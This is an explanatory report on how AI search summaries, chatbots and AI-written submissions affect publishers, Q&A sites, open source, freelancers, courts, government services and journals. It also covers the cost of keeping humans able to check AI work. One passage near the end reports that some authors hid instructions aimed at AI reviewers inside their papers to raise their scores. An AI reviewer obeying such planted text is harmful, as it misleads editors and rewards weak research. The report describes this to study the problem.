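Since May 2024, Google has shown all its US users AI Overviews, AI-written answers that usually appear above the links. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, gave the most alarming estimate of their effect in *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, a submission to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In June and July 2025, British desktop users clicked through to the Daily Mail 25.23% of the time when it ranked in the top ten results and no overview appeared. The rate was 2.79%, or 89% lower, when an overview appeared with a visible Daily Mail link.

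This figure compares two kinds of results page over the same few weeks, although some press reports describe it as a fall in click rates during 2025. People who saw overviews may have been less likely to click anyway, for example because they wanted a single fact. Overviews also appeared for only about 14% of the search terms that DMG Media tracked. If those terms were otherwise typical and overviews caused the whole difference, the site would have lost only about 12% of its search clicks. A Pew Research Center study found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one, but it has a similar weakness because the searches were not the same.

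Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved this problem with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For a second group, it left the page unchanged. The extension also recorded which searches would have produced an overview, about 42% of the total.

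| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other sites per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click to another site | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other sites per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Overviews cut clicks by 38% on searches where they appeared. A June 2026 revision, reported by PPC Land, raised the estimate to 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Almost all the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page.

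Across all searches, the fall was about 19%. At that rate, a news site that got a third of its visits from search would lose about 6% of its total visits, far less than the 37% that the biggest sites have lost since their peak. The experiment could understate the damage because it left out phones and people who had replaced Google with a chatbot, and Google has since expanded its AI features. A third group in the experiment, whom the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, made only 0.36 clicks per search. However, many people dropped out of that group, and those who stayed may not be typical.

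Google disputes the publishers' account. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said that total clicks are "relatively stable", and another executive, Nick Fox, told the BBC that "the web is thriving", according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Total clicks could stay stable even if each overview reduces them, because people may search more, or click more on videos and forums and less on news. But in the experiment, overviews did not make people search more. Reid has also said that the remaining clicks are higher quality because fewer people leave a page immediately. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how quickly people left or how long they stayed.

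Users seemed to gain little from the overviews. People who went without them were just as satisfied with Google and found information just as easily, and more than 95% noticed no change or were unsure. A survey after two weeks could miss small time savings, but a large benefit should have shown up.

Google may still feel unable to drop the feature, because a search engine that stopped answering questions directly might lose users to rivals that still did. MarketWatch's *The internet is 'dying'* (2026) reports that growth in Google's search advertising revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, while more people took their questions to chatbots.

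### Whether publishers produce less

A fall in visits does not always mean a fall in revenue. Newsweek's visits were down 61% in September 2026, the largest fall among the 50 biggest US sites. Yet in July its chief executive had expected annual revenue to rise 3% to more than $100 million. The growth came from businesses it had bought, in healthcare advertising and in rankings and events. Those businesses may sustain the company without giving it a reason to hire more reporters.

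Smaller publishers have fewer ways to adapt. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites two extreme cases. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. The paper also cites a survey of premium publishers, whose visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier.

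Job cuts are a better sign than falling traffic that publishers will produce less. Newsweek, the Daily Mail and Axios cut jobs in 2026. The magazine publisher People also planned to lay off about 6% of its staff, even though it had reduced Google's share of its web audience from more than 70% to 20% in five years. Cuts on this scale mean less reporting unless the remaining staff can produce more, perhaps with AI's help. Readers would hardly miss rewrites of other outlets' stories, but it is unclear from the cuts how much of the lost work was rewriting and how much was original reporting.

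### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has lost contributors as well as readers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the other sites. Experienced users also posted less, and average post quality did not change, so AI was replacing more than beginners' questions.

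By December 2025, Stack Overflow users were asking fewer than 4,000 questions a month, compared with about 200,000 at the peak in 2014. The decline was steepest after ChatGPT's release, but it began years earlier. Many newcomers disliked the site's strict moderators, and its archive already answered most common questions.

Programmers clearly gained, since they now get answers in seconds. But the supply of public answers, which also helped strangers who later had the same problem, has shrunk. The theory of knowledge collapse is based on the loss of this kind of by-product. Stack Overflow's owner has sold Google and OpenAI access to the archive, but the volunteers who wrote it get none of the money. AI may eventually need public answers less, because coding agents can read a program's documentation, try a fix and see whether it works.

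Wikipedia has suffered much less. After improving its methods for excluding bots that pose as people, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that Google's AI Overviews cut views of English articles by about 15%. Google began testing the overviews in the United States in March 2024, about five months before it introduced them in India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil. The study therefore compared about 52,000 English articles with versions of the same articles in Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese. The effect was largest for articles about culture and much smaller for those about science and technology.

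The estimate depends heavily on Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's assumption that, without overviews, English articles would have lost the same number of views as articles in the other languages. The average English article had 1,458 views a day before the change and lost 242 of them, while the average article in the other languages had about 153 and lost 21. They therefore attribute about 221 of the 242 lost views to AI. But the English articles lost 16.6% of their views and the others lost 13.5%. If English articles would otherwise have lost the same percentage as the others, the effect of AI would be below 4%. Absolute numbers matter most to a publisher that sells advertisements, but the true effect on Wikipedia could be well below 15%.

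The Wikimedia Foundation has warned that fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors and donors. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that editing fell more for new, popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers than for other articles. This suggests that ChatGPT is replacing Wikipedia for some topics, but not that Wikipedia is losing editors generally. Most edits come from a small group of committed volunteers, who do not depend on a search engine to find the site.

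AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, impose a more direct cost. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth it used for images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of crawlers. Bots caused about 65% of its most expensive traffic. Donors pay for the extra capacity, much as a factory's neighbours bear the harm from its smoke in Pigou's example.

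### Software that AI uses but nobody visits

Open-source software is free to use and modify, but its makers often earn money indirectly, when people who read the documentation buy a paid add-on, hire them as consultants or become sponsors. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when an AI agent, rather than the programmer, chooses and assembles the software. The programmer saves time but no longer reads the documentation, reports bugs or learns who made the software.

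In the model, AI makes software cheaper to build, which increases the use of open-source projects, but it also reduces the contact with users through which makers earn money. If makers have no other way to earn money from their projects, fewer people start and share them, average quality falls, and society ends up worse off despite the gain in productivity. The result is much less worrying for projects such as Linux, whose contributors often work for companies that need the software. AI also reduces the time needed to maintain a project, though maintainers have to spend some of the time they save checking AI-written submissions.

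Tailwind, a toolkit for designing web pages, is the best-known example. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said the toolkit was more popular than ever, but visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. The company laid off three of its four engineers. Wathan disclosed this while explaining why he had not accepted a change that would have made the documentation easier for AI to read.

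If visitors had kept buying at the same rate, revenue would have fallen by about 40% too. The larger fall suggests they were also buying less, probably because AI can produce the ready-made designs that Tailwind sells. That is ordinary competition, but the loss from fewer visits is different because AI agents still use the free toolkit while its makers no longer reach the people who benefit. Google and other companies became sponsors after Wathan's announcement, but few open-source projects get that much publicity.

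### Freelance writing and translation

Freelancers sell one job at a time, so a change in demand shows up quickly. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts on a large freelancing platform for work that AI could easily do, such as writing and coding, had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that needed manual skills. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that freelancers in the most affected occupations on another platform, Upwork, got 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month, and that the best-rated freelancers did no better.

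Translators have faced machine competition for longer. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that by 2023 the country had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs than it would otherwise have had.

Revenue at the freelancing platform Fiverr fell 15.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Fiverr blamed AI partly for disrupting the searches that used to bring it customers, so some of its freelancers may be losing clients who would still have preferred a person. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, also reported fewer customers from search, but its subscription sales had grown by more than 10% for five quarters in a row.

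People almost certainly translate more text than before, because a translation that once cost hundreds of dollars is now nearly free. AI systems were trained to translate using human translations, and existing systems keep that ability when translators change careers. However, these systems may need new human work for rare languages and new terms.

### Which losses are more than competition

| Work | Has output fallen? | Have users gained? | Does AI still need it? |
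|---|---|---|---|
| News | Probably, where publishers have cut reporters | Little measurable gain from search summaries | Yes, for anything new |
| Public programming answers | Yes, sharply | Yes | Less as AI learns to test its own fixes |
| Wikipedia | No clear fall | Some readers get quicker answers | Yes |
| Open-source software | No general fall yet | Yes | Yes |
| Freelance writing and translation | Probably not | Yes, through lower prices | Partly |

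Freelance work fits the story of Pigou's canal best, because freelancers suffer painful losses but their former customers get more for less money. The story fits news least well, because search summaries depend on publishers' reporting, reduce visits to their sites and seem to give users little benefit. However, summaries explain only part of the fall in traffic, and some publishers are still growing.

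Stack Overflow's decline is harder to classify as an external cost. Its users gained from AI, and the public answers they stopped writing are worth less now that AI can supply similar ones. The loss becomes a serious external cost only if AI cannot solve new problems without such answers, and nobody has yet measured whether it can. In open source, the harm depends on whether software makers find another way to be paid before they give up.

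None of these industries has disappeared. The losses for which AI companies have not compensated them are much smaller than their total losses, and are the part that licences and opt-outs could reduce.

### Licences, crawler charges and opt-outs

Google says about 400 publishers, including The Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times, take part in its news licensing pilot. The Information reported in *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* that, in a separate test, Google pays roughly 100 digital publishers based on how much their content contributes to AI answers. By September it was expanding a scheme of this kind (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Payment by contribution gives publishers a better incentive than a fee for old articles, because new reporting can earn more. But Agarwal and Sen warn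 that small publishers have little power to negotiate, and that licence fees don't replace the subscribers a site gains when people visit it.

Wikipedia remains free for AI companies to copy, but several, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, pay the Wikimedia Foundation for faster and more reliable access. These payments help with the cost of serving crawlers while keeping the encyclopedia open to everyone.

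Websites can also charge crawlers directly. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, began testing a system that lets a site demand payment for each page a crawler copies. It works only if the site can identify the crawler and is willing to turn it away. After a fall in visits from Google, Reddit said it would require people to log in, partly to keep AI bots out. This will also inconvenience readers who used its discussions without an account.

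Blocking Google is riskier. DMG Media told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it could not keep its articles out of Google's AI features without also losing ordinary search traffic. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers opt out of the AI features while staying in ordinary search. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), publishers can withhold a single page or a whole section of a site from AI answers, and Google may not rank them lower in ordinary search for doing so. Google must also credit its sources clearly and give publishers data on how people use their content in AI features.

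By July, Google was testing the opt-out controls, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026). Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* that some publishers were waiting for this data, which Google had to provide in Britain by 3 December. Tobitt (2026) reported in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that publishers with new Google deals cannot opt out of AI indexing.

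An opt-out does little for a publisher that uses it alone. If one newspaper withholds its report of a football match, Google can summarize another's, and readers still have no need to click. If every newspaper withheld its report, the summary would get worse or disappear, but each newspaper would then have a reason to accept payment to opt back in. The opt-out protects exclusive stories better than routine coverage, because Google has no other source to summarize.

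American publishers have had less success in court. The federal judge Amit Mehta dismissed competition claims against Google by Penske Media and the education company Chegg, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. The European Commission is also examining AI Overviews. In Britain, Google has until March 2027 to comply fully with the CMA's order. The CMA has said it may bring forward measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value" if the new controls are not enough.

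## What has happened to courts, public services and journals

Many courts, government offices and journals now receive far more to read than they did a few years ago, although AI is rarely the only possible cause. Most have kept up so far, some by recruiting more volunteers and others by turning people away.

### Surges in government services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for flooding in 12 countries. They used AI models to search 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, courts and freedom-of-information requests, and checked the results by hand. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 passed three tests:

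1. AI could make the service easier to use in some specific way, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Demand for the service had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
3. A government source, or a reputable outside source such as an established news outlet, had attributed the change to AI.

The 84 cases came from 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

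Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both happening in 42. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed most of the rise to AI. Some of the letters they received were over 4,000 pages long. In 87% of all the cases studied, people used AI to write fluent legal text and did everything else themselves. AI agents that navigate government websites on their own do not yet seem to be causing surges in requests.

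The study by Schmitz and colleagues cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI has caused. Demand for a public service also changes with the law and the economy, and an overstretched agency may find it convenient to blame AI for its backlog, as some companies do for their layoffs. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures for demand over time. The study charts 12 services, and only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while others had already started. But the study also leaves out any surge that nobody publicly linked to AI. Some may go unnoticed because officials can often recognize AI's style in a long letter, but not in a form with short boxes.

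A surge in patent applications in Japan shows that AI's role in such increases can be uncertain. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. But AI drafting tools had been spreading for years, so they alone can hardly explain why applications nearly tripled in one month.

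A flood of comments in a public consultation can distort a decision as well as delay it, because officials may treat the number of comments as a measure of public feeling. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, rejected a plan to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 messages against it. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the messages came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning tools. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. A letter drafted by AI still expresses a resident's opinion if the resident approved it, and these few replies don't show how many of the other senders had approved theirs or that the messages changed anyone's vote.

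### Self-represented cases in American courts

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. Until 2022, people represented themselves in about 11% of cases. In the year to September 2025, they did so in 16.8% of cases. That was 41,490 cases, up from an earlier average of about 23,200 a year.

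Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was largest in disputes where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases. Patent and securities cases, which need months of expert work, barely changed. We would expect this pattern if AI had made complaints easier to write.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. This shows that AI text is spreading in court documents. It doesn't show that AI brought the new plaintiffs to court, because the sample includes complaints by lawyers and has too few by people without lawyers.

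Courts now have more to process. Each motion, response and order adds an entry to the case's record, called the docket. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case generated about 23 entries in its first 180 days, up from 17 before AI. A case with lawyers generated about 22, up from 18. There are also more self-represented cases than before, so their total entries per court rose by 158%.

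Yet these cases take no longer to finish, as about the same share ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges may be working longer hours or spending less time on each document, and some routine docket entries need little attention. Shah and Levy doubt that courts can absorb growth indefinitely, because only Congress can add federal judges and current guidance forbids judges to draft their opinions with AI. They expect a larger effect in state courts, which handle over 90% of civil cases and have simpler rules, but they have not measured it.

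### Whether AI explains the new lawsuits

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship could explain the rise in self-representation as well as AI does. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. That would produce more self-represented defendants, but their number fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896 while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Hardship could still matter if it led more people to sue without a lawyer. According to the paper's analysis of the same data, the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT.

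Georgetown Law also notes that the Trump administration cut back federal enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights in 2025, which may have left people to bring their own cases. This could explain part of the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the year to September 2024.

Its other main objection is that AI detectors are unreliable and that nobody had tested this one on legal documents. The detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely mistakes a person's legal writing for AI's, but this doesn't show how much AI text it misses. Georgetown Law also wrongly treats all 1,600 complaints in the sample as filed by people representing themselves.

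The timing and the types of case make it likely that AI contributed to the increase, but the data cannot show how much is due to AI and how much to debt and politics. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase.

### Burden or better access to justice

Georgetown Law objects most strongly to describing these people as a burden. Many have no other way to get a hearing, and if their claims are sound, the court's time is well spent. Whether flooding courts with cases wastes attention therefore depends on how those cases turn out.

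Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among those resolved within 180 days, the shares were roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side clearly lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side clearly won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Losses and dismissals combined fell only slightly, from 79% before to 76% since. Georgetown Law cites the fall in losses as a sign that people are doing better, but a dismissal is usually a defeat for the plaintiff too.

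Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. For each additional settlement, judges dismissed roughly two and a half more cases. Some of the additional settlements gave people money or a remedy they would not otherwise have had. In others, a defendant may have paid to end a weak claim because fighting it would have cost more.

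*Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that appeared to be AI-written with other complaints, focusing on civil rights and some other federal statutory cases. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law and came disproportionately from first-time plaintiffs. Judges were more likely to dismiss them, and the cases ended at an earlier stage. Cohen-Sasson found no evidence that these plaintiffs won more often.

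This is consistent with Shah and Levy's finding of stable outcomes. If AI wrote 14% of complaints, and judges dismissed 70% of those and 60% of the others, the overall dismissal rate would be 61.4%, which is hard to distinguish from 60%. Cohen-Sasson's comparison also does not show that AI made any complaint worse, because first-time plaintiffs know less about the law, and some would have filed nothing without AI.

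More people are reaching court, and most of them still lose. This could harm everyone else who uses the courts through longer waits or less careful decisions. Waits have not grown longer in the federal data so far, and nobody has measured how carefully judges decide.

### Papers and reviews at a management journal

The evidence of waste is stronger at journals. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the records of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal they help to edit. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. AI-assisted papers accounted for the whole increase, and the number of papers with little or no AI writing fell.

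A detector scored each paper's abstract for how much of it appeared to be written by AI. The table covers papers submitted since ChatGPT's release.

| AI score | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The final gap will probably be smaller than the gap in the last column, because almost a third of the 144 papers in the highest group that went to reviewers had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise. Light use of AI seems to do no harm.

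Heavy AI use may also be a sign of weak research. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score was no longer significantly associated with the editors' decisions. Researchers may turn to AI when they have little to say, or when their employer counts publications. AI-assisted submissions rose more at business schools that had published more in certain journals after a ranking based on those journals appeared in 2005. Staff at these schools already had an incentive to publish, and AI makes it easier to act on it.

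To keep up, the journal raised the number of deputy editors from six to eleven and roughly doubled its active senior editors to 60. Some deputies handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. These editors are volunteers, and authors do not pay for the hours spent rejecting weak papers, so this extra work is one of the clearest negative externalities anyone has measured. It can also spread to other journals, since authors often send rejected papers elsewhere. Rejected papers with the highest AI scores were more likely than others to appear in another journal, but only about eight of them had.

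Reviewers also use AI, and more than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show signs of it. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and found that AI-written ones were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. The AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on which papers the journal rejected, probably because editors relied on the other reviews or on their own judgment. Naito cites an estimate reported in *Nature* that AI fully wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. A reviewer who delegates the work to AI saves several hours, but the author gets a less useful review and the editor has more to do.

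### Limits on submissions to arXiv

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post their papers on the free site arXiv before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable. Physics Today reports that the number of papers is growing partly because of AI, although it had already grown steadily for three decades.

arXiv has tightened its rules at least four times since October 2025. Its computer science section first stopped taking review articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review. According to The Decoder, many of the review articles were little more than annotated bibliographies, which AI can produce in bulk. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring anyone posting for the first time to find an established author in the field who would endorse them. Jones (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council,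 hoped this would discourage unskilled people from "sending some rubbish". It also makes entry harder for a capable newcomer who knows nobody in the field.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have not checked, which CERN Courier (2026) describes as a one-strike rule. Moderators need clear proof, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the AI asking the author to fill in the real numbers, both examples quoted by 404 Media. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. Authors can also avoid the ban by deleting such evidence without improving the paper.

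The simpler October 2026 rule limits each person to two arXiv submissions a month, Naito reports. Moderators can apply the limit without judging a paper or guessing who wrote it, but it treats a productive scientist and a paper mill alike.

### Software maintainers and employers

Volunteers also maintain much of the world's open-source software, reading bug reports and deciding which proposed changes to accept. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), AI-written reports had taken up much of their time and revealed few real problems. Ending the rewards removed a reason to send in doubtful reports, but it also removed an incentive for honest researchers.

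Xu and colleagues studied whether AI can reduce the workload of software maintainers. In February 2025 GitHub introduced an AI tool that comments on proposed changes before a person decides whether to accept them. They compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who did not. Those with the tool then reviewed about 10% more proposals and 14% more comments on each one. People submitted more changes to them in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but later submitted fewer than the comparison group received. Proposals from automated accounts kept rising.

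The tool slightly sped up the acceptance of people's proposals, while proposals from automated accounts took longer to be accepted. Larger changes benefited less because a person still had to understand them.

These results do not measure a surge in AI-written code. Most of the automated accounts follow fixed rules, such as updating a component when a new version appears, and AI agents sent only 1.7% of all proposals. Xu and colleagues also could not tell when a person had used AI to write a change. Maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected more work. Reviewing more proposals can also mean a project is improving faster.

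Employers face a similar problem with job applications, but the best evidence is about lost information on applicants rather than lost time. Galdin and Silbert found that before language models arrived, employers on Freelancer.com would pay more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job, but that this was no longer true afterwards. Galdin and Silbert did not measure how many hours employers now spend reading applications.

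### How institutions can respond

Naito describes the problem with a simple inequality. If V is the number of submissions, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the total time that reviewers have, proper review is possible only when

V × L ≤ C

An institution can reduce V or L, or increase C. The main options have different weaknesses.

| Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
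| Fees | Australia has considered reintroducing them for freedom-of-information requests | Poorer people give up first |
| Limits per person | arXiv's two papers a month | Do not stop submissions getting longer |
| Identity checks | Estonia, Denmark, Singapore and South Korea have mandatory digital identity systems | Take time to build and can shut out people without the right documents |
| Lotteries | A proposal to reject some journal papers unread | Reject good papers along with bad ones |
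| More staff | Extra editors at *Organization Science* | Expensive, and volunteers may run out |
| AI screening | Brazil's checks for fake medical certificates in disability claims | People may learn what the system rewards |
| Redesigned services | South Korea's tool for checking whether case numbers in court filings are real | Larger reforms can take years |

Fees work best when most submissions are worth little to the sender. Suppose an office charges $50 for each appeal. A claimant with a one-in-ten chance of winning $400 would not file, because the appeal is worth only $40 on average. A company that files thousands of appeals worth $200 each would still pay. The fee would remove some weak appeals, but also strong ones from people who do not have $50 to spare. Self-represented cases in federal courts nearly doubled even though the courts charge $405 to file a civil case, a fee they can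 waive for people who cannot pay.

Limits on submissions per person suit journals and arXiv, where one author can produce many papers. They would do much less for courts, because many AI-flagged complaints come from people suing for the first time. A page limit would deal with the 4,000-page letters, although people with complicated cases and no lawyer might struggle to stay within it.

A lottery needs a limit on papers per person too, since authors could otherwise improve their chances by submitting more. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a journal would also have to make it compulsory.

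Naito argues that hiring can only delay overload. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. At *Organization Science*, submissions grew by about 19% a year, so doubling the number of editors would cover roughly four years of growth. These figures hold only if growth continues at the same rate. It may slow once most authors write with AI, because few will be left to start using it.

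AI can add capacity much faster. Xu and colleagues report that one AI conference received more than 23,000 papers in 2026 and produced AI reviews for them within a day. But authors can adapt to an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and policy documents, describes papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers and experiments in which authors raised their scores without improving the evidence. The survey found much less research on how authors respond once a journal introduces rules against these tactics.

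### What the fastest responses cost

Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments will be able to stop most flooding. The strain so far has been moderate, and governments have dealt with earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns, by making it harder to apply or processing requests more efficiently. Governments had responded to AI in 56% of the 84 cases. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, made it harder to submit a request in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13.

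The forecast is based mainly on these precedents, and Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any of the new responses worked. The forecast is also about whether offices can keep functioning, and an office can function well for its staff while failing people who need help.

The fastest response to a surge in submissions is usually to make applying harder. A ministry can raise a fee or block an internet address within days, as Japanese officials did during a consultation on energy policy, whereas a new digital system may take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore worry that governments will resort to these measures in every surge. This would harm people who had sent nothing, because those who are poor, ill or uncomfortable with computers are the most likely to give up, including many whom AI could have helped to apply.

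Some measures avoid this trade-off, but governments have to prepare them before a surge begins. Schmitz and colleagues recommend starting with services where a successful claim is worth a lot of money and difficult paperwork has kept demand down, such as tax refunds and court claims. For these, a secure digital identity would let an office enforce a limit on claims automatically. The office could also fill in what it already knows about an applicant, which would shorten the form even for people who don't use AI.

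## Does human checking survive when AI does the work?

Hiring more editors or clerks helps only if they can still tell good work from bad. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in control rooms where machines had taken over the routine work. The operator still has to watch for faults and take control when one occurs. But after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who have not run the plant for months have also lost some of the skill needed to run it, and handling a fault takes more skill than usual.

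Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula. In its model, people gain skill by dealing with AI's failures and lose it when they leave cases to the AI. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which failures build skill, and γ the rate at which skill fades, the share of cases that people must work on to stay equally skilled is

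h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Suppose φ is ten times γ. If the AI fails in one case in 10, people must work on half of all cases. If it fails in one in 100, they must work on 91%, and the AI saves little labour. This result assumes that people learn more from an AI's failures than from checking its correct answers. If they learned equally from both, better AI would not increase the practice they need.

### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

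Skilled people also need a reason to check. Suppose that checking one AI output takes $2 worth of effort, and that a worker earns a reward only for finding an error. If one output in 10 is wrong, the reward must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it must be at least $2,000. At these minimum rewards, the employer pays an average of $2 per output in both cases, because it pays the larger reward less often.

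Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a more expensive version of this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). In their version, the employer pays for correct outputs and cannot fine workers for wrong ones. When AI is nearly always right, a worker who checks nothing still collects almost all the pay. To make $2 of effort worthwhile, the employer has to offer a large sum for every correct output, including the many that the AI got right by itself. Yin, Su and Li restate and extend this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

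| AI's error rate | Average cost per output if the employer pays for errors found | Average cost per output if it pays for correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $2 | $20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 | $2,000 |

In the last column, both the occasional prize and the total wage bill grow. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules based on accuracy cannot stop the rise, but the minimum cost Yin and colleagues derive for those rules grows much more slowly. Paying workers only for the errors they find looks cheaper, but they might check hundreds of outputs before earning anything, and the employer would have to sort real errors from false alarms.

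Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in AI output and pay workers to correct them. If an employer spoils 5% of outputs and pays $40 for each one corrected, a worker earns $2 on average for each output checked, however good the AI is. Workers must not be able to recognize the planted errors, and the researchers tested the scheme only in simulations that assume rational workers. Bainbridge had advised against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the machine.

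According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, employers may instead delay adopting AI, choose less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or stop checking and accept occasional failures. Not checking can make sense if failures cost less than preventing them. Checking also becomes cheaper if people can predict which tasks the AI does badly and focus on those.

### What professionals do with AI advice

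Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of this bias, following wrong advice despite evidence against it and failing to act because the AI gave no warning. The paper cites a randomized trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias when the model was wrong.

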